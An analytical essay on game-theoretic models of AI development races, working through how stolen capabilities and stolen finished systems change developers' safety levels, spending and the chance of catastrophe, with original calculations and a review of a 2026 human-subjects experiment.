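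The copy also has to arrive while it is still useful. If the AI's value is spread evenly over five years, a loser that has an equally good copy for only the last two recovers at most 40% of its loss. In the running example, the leader's safety level would then be 0.67. If most of the value comes in the first year, a loser that gets its copy in the fourth year recovers almost nothing.

This effect depends on teams expecting the leakage before they choose their safety levels. A theft that surprises everyone after the race enriches the loser but leaves the safety level at 0.4. The leader must also know what the follower expects. If the follower expects to recover half its loss but the leader doesn't know this, the leader still chooses 0.4. If the leader wrongly believes the follower expects to recover half its loss, it chooses 0.8, and the follower overtakes it with a safety level just under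 0.6.

### If the first winner gains a lasting advantage at once

*Strategic Preemption* assumes that the first country to build a safe general AI would quickly dominate its rival militarily and economically, leaving the second mover a share close to zero. A stolen copy would be little use to the loser if the winner could stop it from running the copy. In the 2013 model, φ is then zero. If domination is as bad for the loser as a disaster, L is also zero, and the leader's safety level in the example is only 0.2. A windfall clause may fail too, because a dominant winner could ignore it. Capability leakage during the race would still narrow the gap, and the loser would get no compensation to offset that effect.

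In that paper's model, giving the second mover a small share of the prize would not change much. If the chance of disaster is 20% and a disaster costs each player ten times the investment, the second mover must get 40% of the prize for players to wait as long as is best for them jointly. A share of 10% raises the threshold for deployment by a quarter, but their joint interest requires a fivefold rise.

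Whether a winner would gain such an advantage is disputed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which treats the AI race as a coordination failure, argues that the winner may not take everything if several developers succeed within a short time, or if espionage, independent discovery or proliferation prevents anyone from monopolising the technology. It does not estimate how likely these outcomes are.

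The follower may be unsure whether the winner will dominate completely and leave it nothing. Suppose it puts the chance of this at 50% and otherwise expects the payoffs in the running example. Without leakage, L averages 0.25 and the leader's safety level is about 0.27. If the follower expects to recover half its loss whenever the winner doesn't dominate, L averages 0.375 and the safety level rises to 0.32. If the follower were sure that the winner could not dominate, the same leakage would double the safety level, from 0.4 to 0.8.

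## Which of the two effects is larger?

When teams know everyone's capabilities, or nobody's, the race gets safer if prize leakage (the share of its loss that the loser recovers) is larger than capability leakage (the share of the capability gap that closes), and more dangerous if it is smaller. When each team knows only its own capability, prize leakage has to be much larger than capability leakage to offset it, and sometimes no amount of prize leakage is enough. No published paper combines the two leaks, so the formulas, risk figures and break-even conditions below are original calculations from the payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

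### Both leaks in one formula

Suppose copying costs the winner nothing. A safe AI is then worth W = 1 to the winner and L = 1 − (1 − φ)e to a loser, so effective enmity is (1 − φ)e. Capability leakage multiplies every difference in capability by 1 − λ. Putting both changes into the 2013 results gives these safety levels, each with a ceiling of 1:

- no information: (1 − λ)μ/((1 − φ)en)
- private information, for a team with capability x before the leak: (1 − λ)x/(1 + (n − 1)(1 − φ)e)
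- public information: (1 − λ)Δ/((1 − φ)e)

In the no-information and public-information cases, leakage multiplies the safety level by (1 − λ)/(1 − φ), so the two effects cancel when λ = φ. In the running example, with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 without leakage. If the follower expects to recover half its loss (φ = 0.5), the level is 0.6 when a quarter of the gap closes (λ = 0.25), 0.4 when half closes and 0.2 when three quarters close.

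When both leaks are 0.5 and a stolen copy takes nothing from the winner, the leader's expected payoff stays at 0.4 and the follower's rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If copying does take something from the winner, the leak makes the race safer only when 1 − λ is larger than e′/e, the ratio of effective enmity to ordinary enmity. For example, a copy that moves a tenth of the prize from winner to loser lowers effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.33, which offsets capability leakage of up to a third. A leak that harms both sides raises effective enmity, so any narrowing of the gap adds to the damage.

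Prize leakage also lets a leader with a large lead lose more of that lead before cutting safety. With a gap of 1 and enmity of 0.5, a leader stays fully safe until half the gap has closed. If the follower expects to recover half its loss, the leader stays fully safe until three quarters of the gap has closed.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams with enmity of 1 and a capability range of 1.

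| Leakage | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Capability leakage of 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Prize leakage of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Both at 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Capability leakage of 0.5 halves safety in every column. With no information, prize leakage of 0.5 doubles safety, from 50% to 100%. With public information, it raises average safety from 33% to 58%, short of the 67% that doubling would give, because a quarter of the leaders reach full safety and can't go higher. With private information, it raises safety only from 33% to 44%, which is too little to make up for the halving from capability leakage.

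The cancelling also assumes that both leaks reach every rival. If they reach only one, the other rivals can limit the gain in safety from the expected copy but not the loss from leaked capability. Suppose there are three teams, all with enmity of 0.5, and the second and third are 0.2 and 0.25 behind the leader. Without leaks, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If only the second team can expect a copy, and the copy would recover half its loss, that team would not try to overtake the leader even at a safety level of 0.8. The third team would still overtake a leader above 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the leader's safety level rises only to 0.5. If instead capability leaks only to the second team and closes half its gap, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, just as it would if the leak reached both rivals.

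### Why private information favours the harmful effect

A team that knows only its own capability has to guess how many rivals a small cut in safety would let it pass. More capable rivals choose higher safety levels, so the teams' scores lie closer together than their capabilities do. If each extra unit of capability goes with s′ more safety, scores rise by only 1 − s′ per unit, and a safety cut of 0.01 lets a team pass rivals who are up to 0.01/(1 − s′) more capable.

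With two teams and enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability, so a cut of 0.01 passes a rival who is up to 0.02 more capable. Prize leakage of 0.5 raises the safety level to two thirds of capability, and the same cut then passes a rival who is up to 0.03 more capable. The teams care less about winning, but a smaller cut is now enough to pass the same rival, which offsets part of the gain in safety. This feedback is absent when teams have no information or public information. With no information, all teams choose the same safety level, so the spread of scores equals the spread of capabilities. With public information, the follower knows exactly how large a gap it has to close.

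The algebra is short. A team of capability x stops cutting when the gain from passing more rivals equals the added risk in the cases it would have won anyway, and the condition of Armstrong and colleagues reduces to

(n − 1)e′s = (1 − s′)x.

If safety is a fixed multiple k of capability, then s = kx and s′ = k. This gives (n − 1)e′k = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + (n − 1)e′). Prize leakage shrinks e′ but doesn't change the 1 in the denominator. Capability leakage multiplies the whole expression by 1 − λ.

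Safety is therefore back at its original level when

φ = λ(1 + 1/((n − 1)e)).

With two teams and enmity of 1, prize leakage has to be twice as large as capability leakage to offset it. If a leak closes a quarter of the capability gap, the loser must expect to recover half its loss. If it closes half the gap, the loser must expect to recover everything, and beyond that no prize leakage is enough. At λ = 0.6, the chance of disaster in the race above stays over 73% however close φ comes to 1, compared with 67% without any leak. The formula fails at exactly φ = 1, where nobody minds losing and full safety is an equilibrium, but that would require a perfect and costless copy.

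The largest capability leakage that prize leakage can make up for, as φ approaches 1, depends on the number of teams and on enmity.

| Teams (n) | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

When a race has many teams and high enmity, the private case comes close to the other two, because (n − 1)e is much larger than 1 and most of the pressure to cut safety comes from the fear of losing. In a two-team race with mild enmity, much of the pressure comes from low capability, and compensating the loser doesn't reduce that part.

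### When the copy can cause its own disaster

If the loser's copy has a probability r of causing a disaster for everyone, that risk multiplies both W and L by 1 − r. The teams' safety levels don't change, as in the earlier example with a 10% chance. Bova and colleagues use the same step for their windfall clause, where a factor common to the winner's and the losers' payoffs doesn't affect the firms' decisions.

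The risk to everyone else does change. Both systems are safe with probability s(1 − r), so the total chance of disaster is 1 − s(1 − r). Below the ceiling, and with no information or public information, leakage lowers the total risk only if

(1 − λ)(1 − r) > 1 − φ.

If a quarter of the gap closes and the copy has a 10% chance of causing a disaster (r = 0.1), the loser must expect to recover more than 32.5% of its loss, rather than 25%. In the table above, a copy with r = 0.1 raises the bottom row to 55%, 80% and 70%. If the leader was already fully safe, prize leakage brings no benefit and total risk rises from zero to r.

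The loser's self-interest provides weak protection here. With enmity of 0.5, losing without a copy is worth 0.5 to the loser, and running a copy that recovers half the loss is worth 0.75(1 − r). The loser gains by running the copy whenever r is below one third. At that limit, the copy reduces the value of the safe outcome to the winner by a third, and the winner has no say in the decision. In the running example with both leaks at 0.5, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4, but the total chance of disaster rises from 60% to 73%.

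A fixed r assumes that nothing the teams do during the race affects how safely the loser runs its copy. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop that assumption in an extension of their two-state model. Overall safety there is a weighted average of the winner's level and the loser's, with weight γ on the winner, where γ lies between 0.5 and 1. The chance of disaster rises as the loser's weight grows, although with private information and enmity below 1, states with low capability become more careful. With no information, the safety level is multiplied by

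γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e).

With equal weights and enmity of 1, this halves it. A team bears all the lost speed from its own caution, while part of the benefit goes to a rival if the rival wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect.

When there is a leak, the multiplier removes part of the benefit of compensation. In the first column of the risk table, the two equal leaks left the chance of disaster at 50%. If the theft also gives the loser a system whose safety counts as much as the winner's, the multiplier is 0.75 at the effective enmity of 0.5. Safety then falls to 0.375 and the risk rises to about 63%. The fixed-r case is milder because it adds a danger without making anyone less careful.

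### Spying that changes enmity or information

A theft can also change the enmity between the teams. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons enmity may be high. The states may be old rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race harms the loser's security. A stolen copy reduces the second kind of enmity but may increase the first, and having the copy doesn't offset that increase.

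In the running example, suppose the leak closes a quarter of the gap and the follower expects to recover half its loss. The leader's safety level is then 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. If the theft also adds 0.125 of resentment that the copy does not relieve, effective enmity is 0.375 and the safety level falls back to 0.4. A rise of only a quarter in ordinary enmity, from 0.5 to 0.625, therefore cancels the whole benefit of the leak. Whether spying raises enmity that much is disputed. One reader of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replied that the extra enmity is probably insignificant next to what the rivals already feel.

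Spies also bring back knowledge of how far the other side has got. If both sides learn enough, the race moves from private to public information. For two teams with enmity up to about 0.6, the 2013 formulas make public information the riskier of the two only when the capability range exceeds

((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e).

At an enmity of 0.5, the threshold is 1.67. Emery-Xu and colleagues print a similar condition with a cube in place of the first square, which looks like a misprint because it doesn't follow from the 2013 formulas. After a leak, the comparison uses the range (1 − λ)μ and the enmity e′. Capability leakage narrows the range and prize leakage raises the threshold, so both make it more likely that shared knowledge reduces the risk.

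For two teams with enmity of 0.5 and a range of 2, the chance of disaster is 19% under private information without leakage. If spying sets both leaks at 0.5 but neither team learns the other's capability, the chance rises to 47%. If the spying also makes all capabilities known, it is 23%, because equal leaks cancel under public information. With enmity of 1 and a range of 1, spying that both leaks and informs leaves the risk unchanged at 67%. Spying avoids the larger increase only if both teams know where they stand after the theft. A secret theft that informs only the thief has the same effect as a leak the leader doesn't notice.

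The case for public information is stronger when luck affects who wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the weaker state sometimes wins, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the higher score wins. In their example with enmity of 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44, public information becomes the safer regime once m drops below about 6. They use the Cold War to illustrate how information can slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built quickly. When the United States learned in 1961 that this was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better information earlier might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, revealed that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the United States revived a satellite programme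 it had neglected. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are weak evidence for it, and neither involved theft of technology.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh give a different reason why secrecy can be dangerous. In their model, a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm that breaks a pause build a larger lead before its rival can respond, so restraint is harder to sustain. Spying that shortened the lag would make cheating less attractive, even if the spies also stole some capability. The 2013 model has no pauses, so it omits this benefit.

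### How timing sets the balance

The date of a leak affects both parameters. The next table continues the running example with invented but plausible values for a single theft at different dates, assuming that both sides expect the theft when they choose their safety levels.

| Date of the theft | λ | φ | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: the stolen prototype is worthless by the end | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
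| Midway: the stolen model keeps some value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Just before the finish: little time to use it | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| After the finish | 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

Early thefts act mostly through capability leakage and late ones mostly through prize leakage. In the model, the most dangerous thefts happen early enough to change the race and take something nobody will want after it ends. Without any leak, ordinary enmity of 0.5 gives a level of 0.4, so the leaks in the first two rows make the race more dangerous and those in the last two make it safer. The order of the rows is more reliable than their numbers.

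A leak can also happen after the teams have chosen their safety levels but before the race ends. The rival then copies the leader's progress, including whatever the leader gained by skipping precautions. If the leak closes the same share of each rival's score gap with the leader, the ranking doesn't change. If the highest score also always wins, the leak gives the teams no reason to choose different safety levels.

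When luck affects who wins, such a leak makes the race safer. In the contest that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, the chance of winning depends on m times the lead in score. At m = 10, a lead of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of winning. If half of any lead leaks away, that chance falls to 62%, the same as if m were 5. Cutting safety then raises the chance of winning by less, because half of the advantage goes to the rival.

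The difference is large. With no information, two teams, an enmity of 1, a range of 1 and m = 10, the formula gives a 42% chance of disaster without leakage. An expected leak of half the lead in score lowers this to 31%. If a leak of the same size comes before the teams choose their precautions, it narrows only the gap in capability and raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 66%.

The same mechanism helps explain why complete sharing slows the labs in Gan's model. Under complete sharing, the advantage from going faster also leaks to rivals, and each lab's research adds danger at every lab's frontier. After a single early theft, by contrast, the thief catches up and then keeps everything it gains by cutting safety.

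## Do other race models agree that close races are more dangerous?

Only some race models agree. In the 2013 model, a smaller gap always lowers safety, because the leader's safety level is Δ/e, the capability gap divided by enmity. In two other models, a close race can be safer when a follower that cuts safety has a real chance of winning, though in one of them the rivals must also be hostile. A 2026 experiment with human participants offers only weak evidence either way.

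### A follower that can deploy early

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. The report, released by the Centre for the Governance of AI, is marked as preliminary on its front page and seems never to have appeared in a journal.

Two states compete to be the first to use a dangerous technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, visible to both, and a fixed chance of rising one level in each period. In every period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology, and its knowledge level limits how powerful that version can be. A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. More powerful versions are more likely to win. A version below the state's level is less dangerous because the state understands it better. At level 3, a state wins without risk.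 The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 after a disaster. Each payoff is 1 less than in the 2013 model.

The numbers below are invented to fit the model's conditions, and the results are original calculations. The leader is at level 2 and the follower at level 1. The weak version of the technology ends the race in 30% of attempts, whoever uses it. When the follower uses it, the chance of winning is 15% and the chance of disaster is 15%. A state at level 2 can use an equally effective version with a 28% chance of winning and a 2% chance of disaster, or its most powerful version with a 30% chance of winning and a 15% chance of disaster. Each state has a 10% chance per period of moving up a level.

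Suppose first that both states are at level 2. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose e/2, where e is enmity. Attempting with the weak version removes that expected loss in 30% of cases but adds a 2% chance of disaster. The attempt is worthwhile when 0.3 × e/2 is more than 0.02, or when e is above about 0.13. Above that point both states deploy the weak version, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is 5.6%.

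A follower at level 1 gambles when enmity is 0.8 but waits when it is 0.4. At 0.8, a follower that only waits expects a payoff of about −0.76, because the leader keeps trying and usually wins. A gamble ends the race in 30% of attempts, which avoids an expected loss of about 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.23, while the risk of disaster lowers the expected payoff by 0.15. At 0.4, waiting has an expected payoff of about −0.41, so a gamble would avoid a loss of only 0.12, which is less than the 0.15 lost to disaster risk.

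The table gives the chance of disaster for three levels of enmity. When there are several equilibria, it shows the least dangerous one, as Stafford and colleagues do.

| Enmity (e) | What the states do while there is a gap | Disaster, starting with a gap | Disaster, starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Both wait | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.4 | Leader deploys the weak version, follower waits | 5.4% | 5.6% |
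| 0.8 | Both deploy the weak version | 24% | 5.6% |

At low enmity, catching up roughly doubles the risk because two states that would have waited now deploy early. At high enmity, catching up removes most of the risk because the follower can now compete with a version it understands.

Stafford and colleagues prove that whether a level race or a race with a gap is riskier depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the weak version ends the race. When this product is above a threshold, the race with a gap is riskier. Below the threshold, the level race is riskier, until the product is so low that nobody deploys before level 3. The proof assumes that using a version carefully carries little risk, that using it carelessly carries moderate risk, and that knowledge grows either very slowly or very fast. Their numerical calculations suggest that a level race is also safer at high enmity in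 many other settings.

Catching up can do more harm than the table shows. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version nearly always ends the race. If that version has an 18% chance of causing a disaster, rivals who are level both use it, while a follower still waits. Calculating from their parameters gives a 9% chance of disaster with a gap and 19% without one.

The pattern largely holds in three extensions: one where a disaster hurts only the state that caused it, one without the perfectly safe level 3, and one with more states. With three states and intermediate enmity, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one follower.

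### What a leak would do in that model

A leak that lifts the follower from level 1 to level 2 corresponds to complete capability leakage. It would reduce the risk from 24% to 5.6% in the high-enmity example and raise it from 2.7% to 5.6% in the low-enmity one.

A smaller leak may have the opposite effect. Stafford and colleagues point out that overall risk is often lowest when the follower is so far behind that even a gamble is hopeless. As the follower starts to catch up, it becomes more reckless. When enmity is high, a leak that makes the follower's rushed attempt more likely to succeed but still leaves it behind can therefore raise the risk. A further leak that brings the follower level can lower the risk again. The 2013 model has no such turning point, because more leakage always either lowers safety or uses up slack.

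They also ask what would happen if great powers could no longer keep secrets from one another. Hostile rivals should take fewer risks when their knowledge is equal than when one is behind. But openness would also turn followers with no hope of winning into capable competitors, and a state with a temporary lead would have a reason to use it before it disappeared. They suspect that additional competitors would increase the danger, because each would have less hope of reaching a safe version first. They leave these questions for future work and do not model leakage.

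A leak of safety knowledge can backfire too. In the example with enmity of 0.3, suppose both states learn how to cut the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 19%. Evenly matched rivals prefer the weak version at 22% but switch to the powerful one at 19%. In a race that starts with a gap, the chance of disaster then rises from 3.7% to 9.6%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Once the technology is safe enough that everyone uses the most powerful version, any further improvement lowers the risk.

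### A race that luck can decide

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the single safety choice of the 2013 model but also let luck affect who wins. Luck matters less as decisiveness (m) rises. In the peer-reviewed version, published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in November 2023, they prove that the public-information case has exactly one equilibrium for each value of m, and that the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e as m grows without limit.

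For level teams the equilibrium has a simple form, which the article does not print. At equal scores, giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by m/4 per unit, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut costs half a unit in expectation, because the team wins half the time. The two balance when

s = 2/(me),

with a ceiling of 1. With enmity of 0.5 and m = 10, level teams keep a safety level of 0.4, whereas in the 2013 model they would have none.

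Solving the same conditions for unequal teams gives the following chances of disaster, with enmity at 0.5.

| Decisiveness | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.2 | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score always wins | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| m = 10 | 15% | 51% | 60% |
| m = 5 | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| m = 4 | 3.9% | 3.5% | 0% |

Closer races are more dangerous when m is at least 5, as in the 2013 model, but the effect weakens as m falls and luck matters more. A leak that completely closes a gap of 0.2 adds 40 percentage points of risk when the highest score always wins, 9 at m = 10 and 5 at m = 5.

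At m = 4 the effect reverses. A team that leads by 0.1 wins only 60% of the time, so cutting safety achieves little and level teams take every precaution. A follower that is 0.2 behind still cuts its safety level to about 0.91, because carelessness hurts it only in the races it wins, and it wins fewer of them. The leader stays fully safe, so all the risk comes from the occasional race the follower wins. A leak that made the teams level would remove that risk. The reversal is small, since the risk never gets much above 4% in this example, and it appears only when m is close to 2/e or below.

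Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published key results. By 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining work well. It then raised spending sharply, and in 1945 it conducted the first nuclear test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows this path, a leak shortly before the finish would narrow the gap when it matters most. The United States also entered the war during those years, so the history is open to other readings.

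### Learning how large the gap is

The table assumes that both teams know the gap between them. Learning the gap can ease the race if the follower is far behind, because the follower sees that cutting safety would be futile, but it can intensify the race if the teams turn out to be close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four historical races by how much the follower knew and how far behind it was. Two are the missile race and the space race, and the other two are calmer. Most states without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and accept the limits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for civilian technology. South Africa hid its bomb programme, which had produced six weapons by 1990, and no rival raced against it. Enmity, secrecy and outside pressure differed across all four cases, so comparing them cannot show that the gap between leader and follower caused the outcome.

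Under private information, a team's safety level depends only on its own capability. Suppose the highest score always wins and a leak reaches the follower without anyone else knowing. The leader doesn't change its safety level, and the follower, now stronger, becomes more careful. The follower's score rises but stays below the leader's as long as some capability gap remains, so the leader still wins at the same safety level and the chance of disaster doesn't change. In the public regime, a secret theft lets the follower overtake. It can't do this under private information because it doesn't know what safety level it has to beat. A spy who copied the leader's model would probably learn that level too, so this protection is fragile.

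### What people did in an experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play companies in a technology race. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, each participant chose Safe, which moved their company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The company with more steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split it. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the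 group. The loser faced no such risk.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions: that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured by a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations.

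The researchers added the 10% group later. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than either of the other groups. But 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis done after these predictions failed. When both players had just chosen Safe, a participant who was one step further ahead had about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. The p-value is 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and it rises to 0.11 when the regression leaves out the participant's first-round choice. When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, being further ahead was instead associated with higher odds of choosing Unsafe.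 In a simpler regression that does not separate these cases, participants who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is therefore fragile.

The rival's behaviour was much more strongly associated with the choices. In the simpler regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. The payoffs help explain this. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Against an opponent who always chose Unsafe, a player who always chose Safe would lose the race and earn 5.4 units. Always choosing Unsafe too would earn more at each level of risk, with an expected 61 units at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 units at 60% and 6.8 units at 90%.

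Even if the effect of position is real, the estimate can't show whether close races are more dangerous overall, because the fitted model assumes that being a step behind raises a player's rate of Unsafe choices by about as much as being a step ahead lowers it. If two players would each choose Unsafe 55% of the time when level, the estimate puts the follower at about 62% and the leader at about 48% when they are one step apart, so the average stays at 55%. A leak that gave the follower the missing step would make it more careful and the leader less careful by about the same amount.

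The experiment has only limited bearing on states and companies. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds over about ten rounds, and only the winner could suffer a setback. In the race models, a disaster harms everyone, which gives a follower a reason to let a careful leader win, but participants had no such reason. Every participant also had a rival, so we cannot tell from the data how much competition itself adds to risk-taking. And participants got ahead or fell behind through their own choices, whereas a leak changes a team's position from outside. A better test would randomly give some lagging players, but not others, part of the leader's progress. For now, the experiment gives moderate evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, and little evidence about how the size of the gap affects risk-taking.

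### Can the follower still win by gambling?

The models' results differ mainly because they give the follower different chances of winning from behind. In the 2013 model, the follower never wins by gambling, so all the risk comes from the safety the leader gives up to deter the follower.

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the leader can't deter the follower in this way. If the follower gets a turn, its rushed deployment has the same chance of success however far ahead the leader is. The leader can deploy a more powerful version first, but that adds its own risk. With high enmity, most of the danger then comes from gambles the follower actually takes, and a leak that gives it a safer way to compete removes its reason to gamble. The model with decisiveness covers both cases. At high m, the follower can win only by cutting safety a great deal, which the leader has to guard against, while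 at low m luck gives the follower a chance anyway.

For AI, the effect of a leak depends largely on what it contains. When a follower rises a level in the model by Stafford and colleagues, it also learns to use the weak version more safely. A thief who copies a finished AI system may get its power without the tests and methods that make it safe to use. In the example with enmity of 0.4, the follower waits because its rushed version has a 15% chance of winning and a 15% chance of disaster. Suppose a stolen system raises the chance of winning to 40% without changing the chance of disaster. An attempt would then end the race 55% of the time, which avoids an expected loss of 0.55 × 0.41 = 0.23 but adds an expected loss of 0.15 from disaster. Unless the leader changes its behaviour, a follower that used to wait would now make the attempt.

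## Does leakage also slow the pace of development?

Leakage usually gives a developer less reason to spend on speed, because rivals get part of the benefit. But it does not always slow every developer. A follower that can copy easily may advance faster while the leader spends less, and a single theft that advances a lagging rival can give the leader a reason to go further.

The 2013 model can't show whether leakage slows development, because its teams can't buy capability. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) points out that several later race models have the same limitation, although real developers must pay for staff and computing power to gain capability.

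### A contest over spending

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth V, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their total spending. If one spends x and the other y, the first expects to gain Vx/(x + y) − x. An extra unit of spending raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so the developer stops adding money when V times this amount equals 1, the cost of the unit. Both developers face the same choice, so each spends V/4. With a prize of 100, each spends 25.

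Now let the loser receive a share θ of the prize and the winner keep the rest. Winning is then worth only (1 − 2θ)V more than losing, and each developer spends

(1 − 2θ)V/4.

For a leak during the race, suppose a fraction β of each developer's spending also counts for its rival. An extra unit adds 1 to the developer's own progress and β to the rival's, so the lead grows by only 1 − β while total progress grows by 1 + β. Each developer then spends

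(1 − β)V/(4(1 + β)).

The table gives results for a prize of 100. Progress means a developer's own spending plus whatever leaks to it. These contest results, and all later results that add a leak to a published model, are original calculations.

| Leak | Spending by each | Progress of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 |
| Loser gets a fifth of the prize (θ = 0.2) | 15 | 15 |
| A quarter of spending helps the rival (β = 0.25) | 15 | 18.75 |
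| Both | 9 | 11.25 |

The two leaks have opposite effects on the safety levels teams choose, but both reduce spending on speed. Each alone cuts it from 25 to 15, and together they cut it to 9. The leak during the race slows progress less, because each developer also gains capability from its rivals.

A leak during the race can both narrow the gap and reduce spending. Suppose one developer spends 30 and the other 10, and each gains a quarter of what the other spends. Their progress is then 32.5 and 17.5, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 15 and the bigger spender's chance of winning falls from 75% to 65%. A developer that expects this has less reason to spend 30.

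Spending depends on the difference between the winner's value and the loser's, whereas safety in the 2013 model depends on their ratio. If a leak lowers both values by 20, the developers still spend 25 each. If the loser gains 20 and the winner loses nothing, they spend 20 each.

### A follower that copies cheaply

With equal costs and leaks in both directions, both developers always progress more slowly than they would without leakage. The result changes if the follower is less efficient and the leak runs only from the leader to the follower.

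Suppose progress costs the follower three times as much as it costs the leader. Without leakage, the leader makes 18.75 units of progress and the follower 6.25. If a quarter of the leader's progress also reaches the follower, the leader cuts back to 13.3. The follower makes only 4.4 units itself but receives another 3.3, for a total of 7.8. The frontier slows by 29%, the follower speeds up by 24%, and the gap between them falls from 12.5 to 5.5.

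In this version of the contest, a small one-way leak speeds up the follower whenever its costs are higher than the leader's. If their costs are equal, the follower cuts its own research by slightly more than it gains from the leak, and its progress falls from 25 to 24.7. Copying therefore matters most for a rival that would struggle to make the same progress alone.

Slower spending isn't necessarily safer. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. When a higher price leads identical developers to buy less, safety improves only if higher performance makes it hard enough to achieve. If both kinds of research have square-root returns, this means a 1% gain in performance must reduce the safety a given budget buys by more than 1%. The model has no leakage term, but Jensen and colleagues do study subsidies that bring a less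 productive developer closer to its rival. When safety and performance conflict sharply, these subsidies lead both developers to cut corners on safety.

According to Jensen and colleagues, Stafford and Trager found in a related model that a leader whose rival is not too close has an incentive to share some technology if the rival leaves the race in return. An involuntary leak gives the rival the technology without requiring it to leave.

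### Three labs in a shared takeoff

Four working papers from 2026, none peer-reviewed by a journal, study how fast developers move when a disaster would harm all of them. Three have no term for partial leakage, and the fourth's abstract doesn't mention one, but all four contain quantities that leakage would change.

Gan models a takeoff, the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, which makes each later stage less dangerous. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

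| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, a head start counts half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, a head start counts for nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

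The labs race because each will accept a delay only if the delay greatly reduces the danger. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the takeoff. A total of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the total by at least 0.083, while under a common rule 0.0025 is enough. The contest for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083. Another 0.005 comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds, and the last 0.0025 is ordinary impatience.

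Leakage would reduce the contest part. If the winner keeps two thirds of the prize and each loser gets a sixth, the effect is exactly the same as halving the prize's share of what the labs have at stake, and the takeoff lengthens to 29.4 months. A leak that halved every head start would weaken the contest by the same amount, but it would also bring rivals' dangerous stages forward, so the table's third row is only a rough guide to that case. Complete sharing ends the contest and makes each lab take into account all the danger it adds, so the labs slow to the pace of the common rule.

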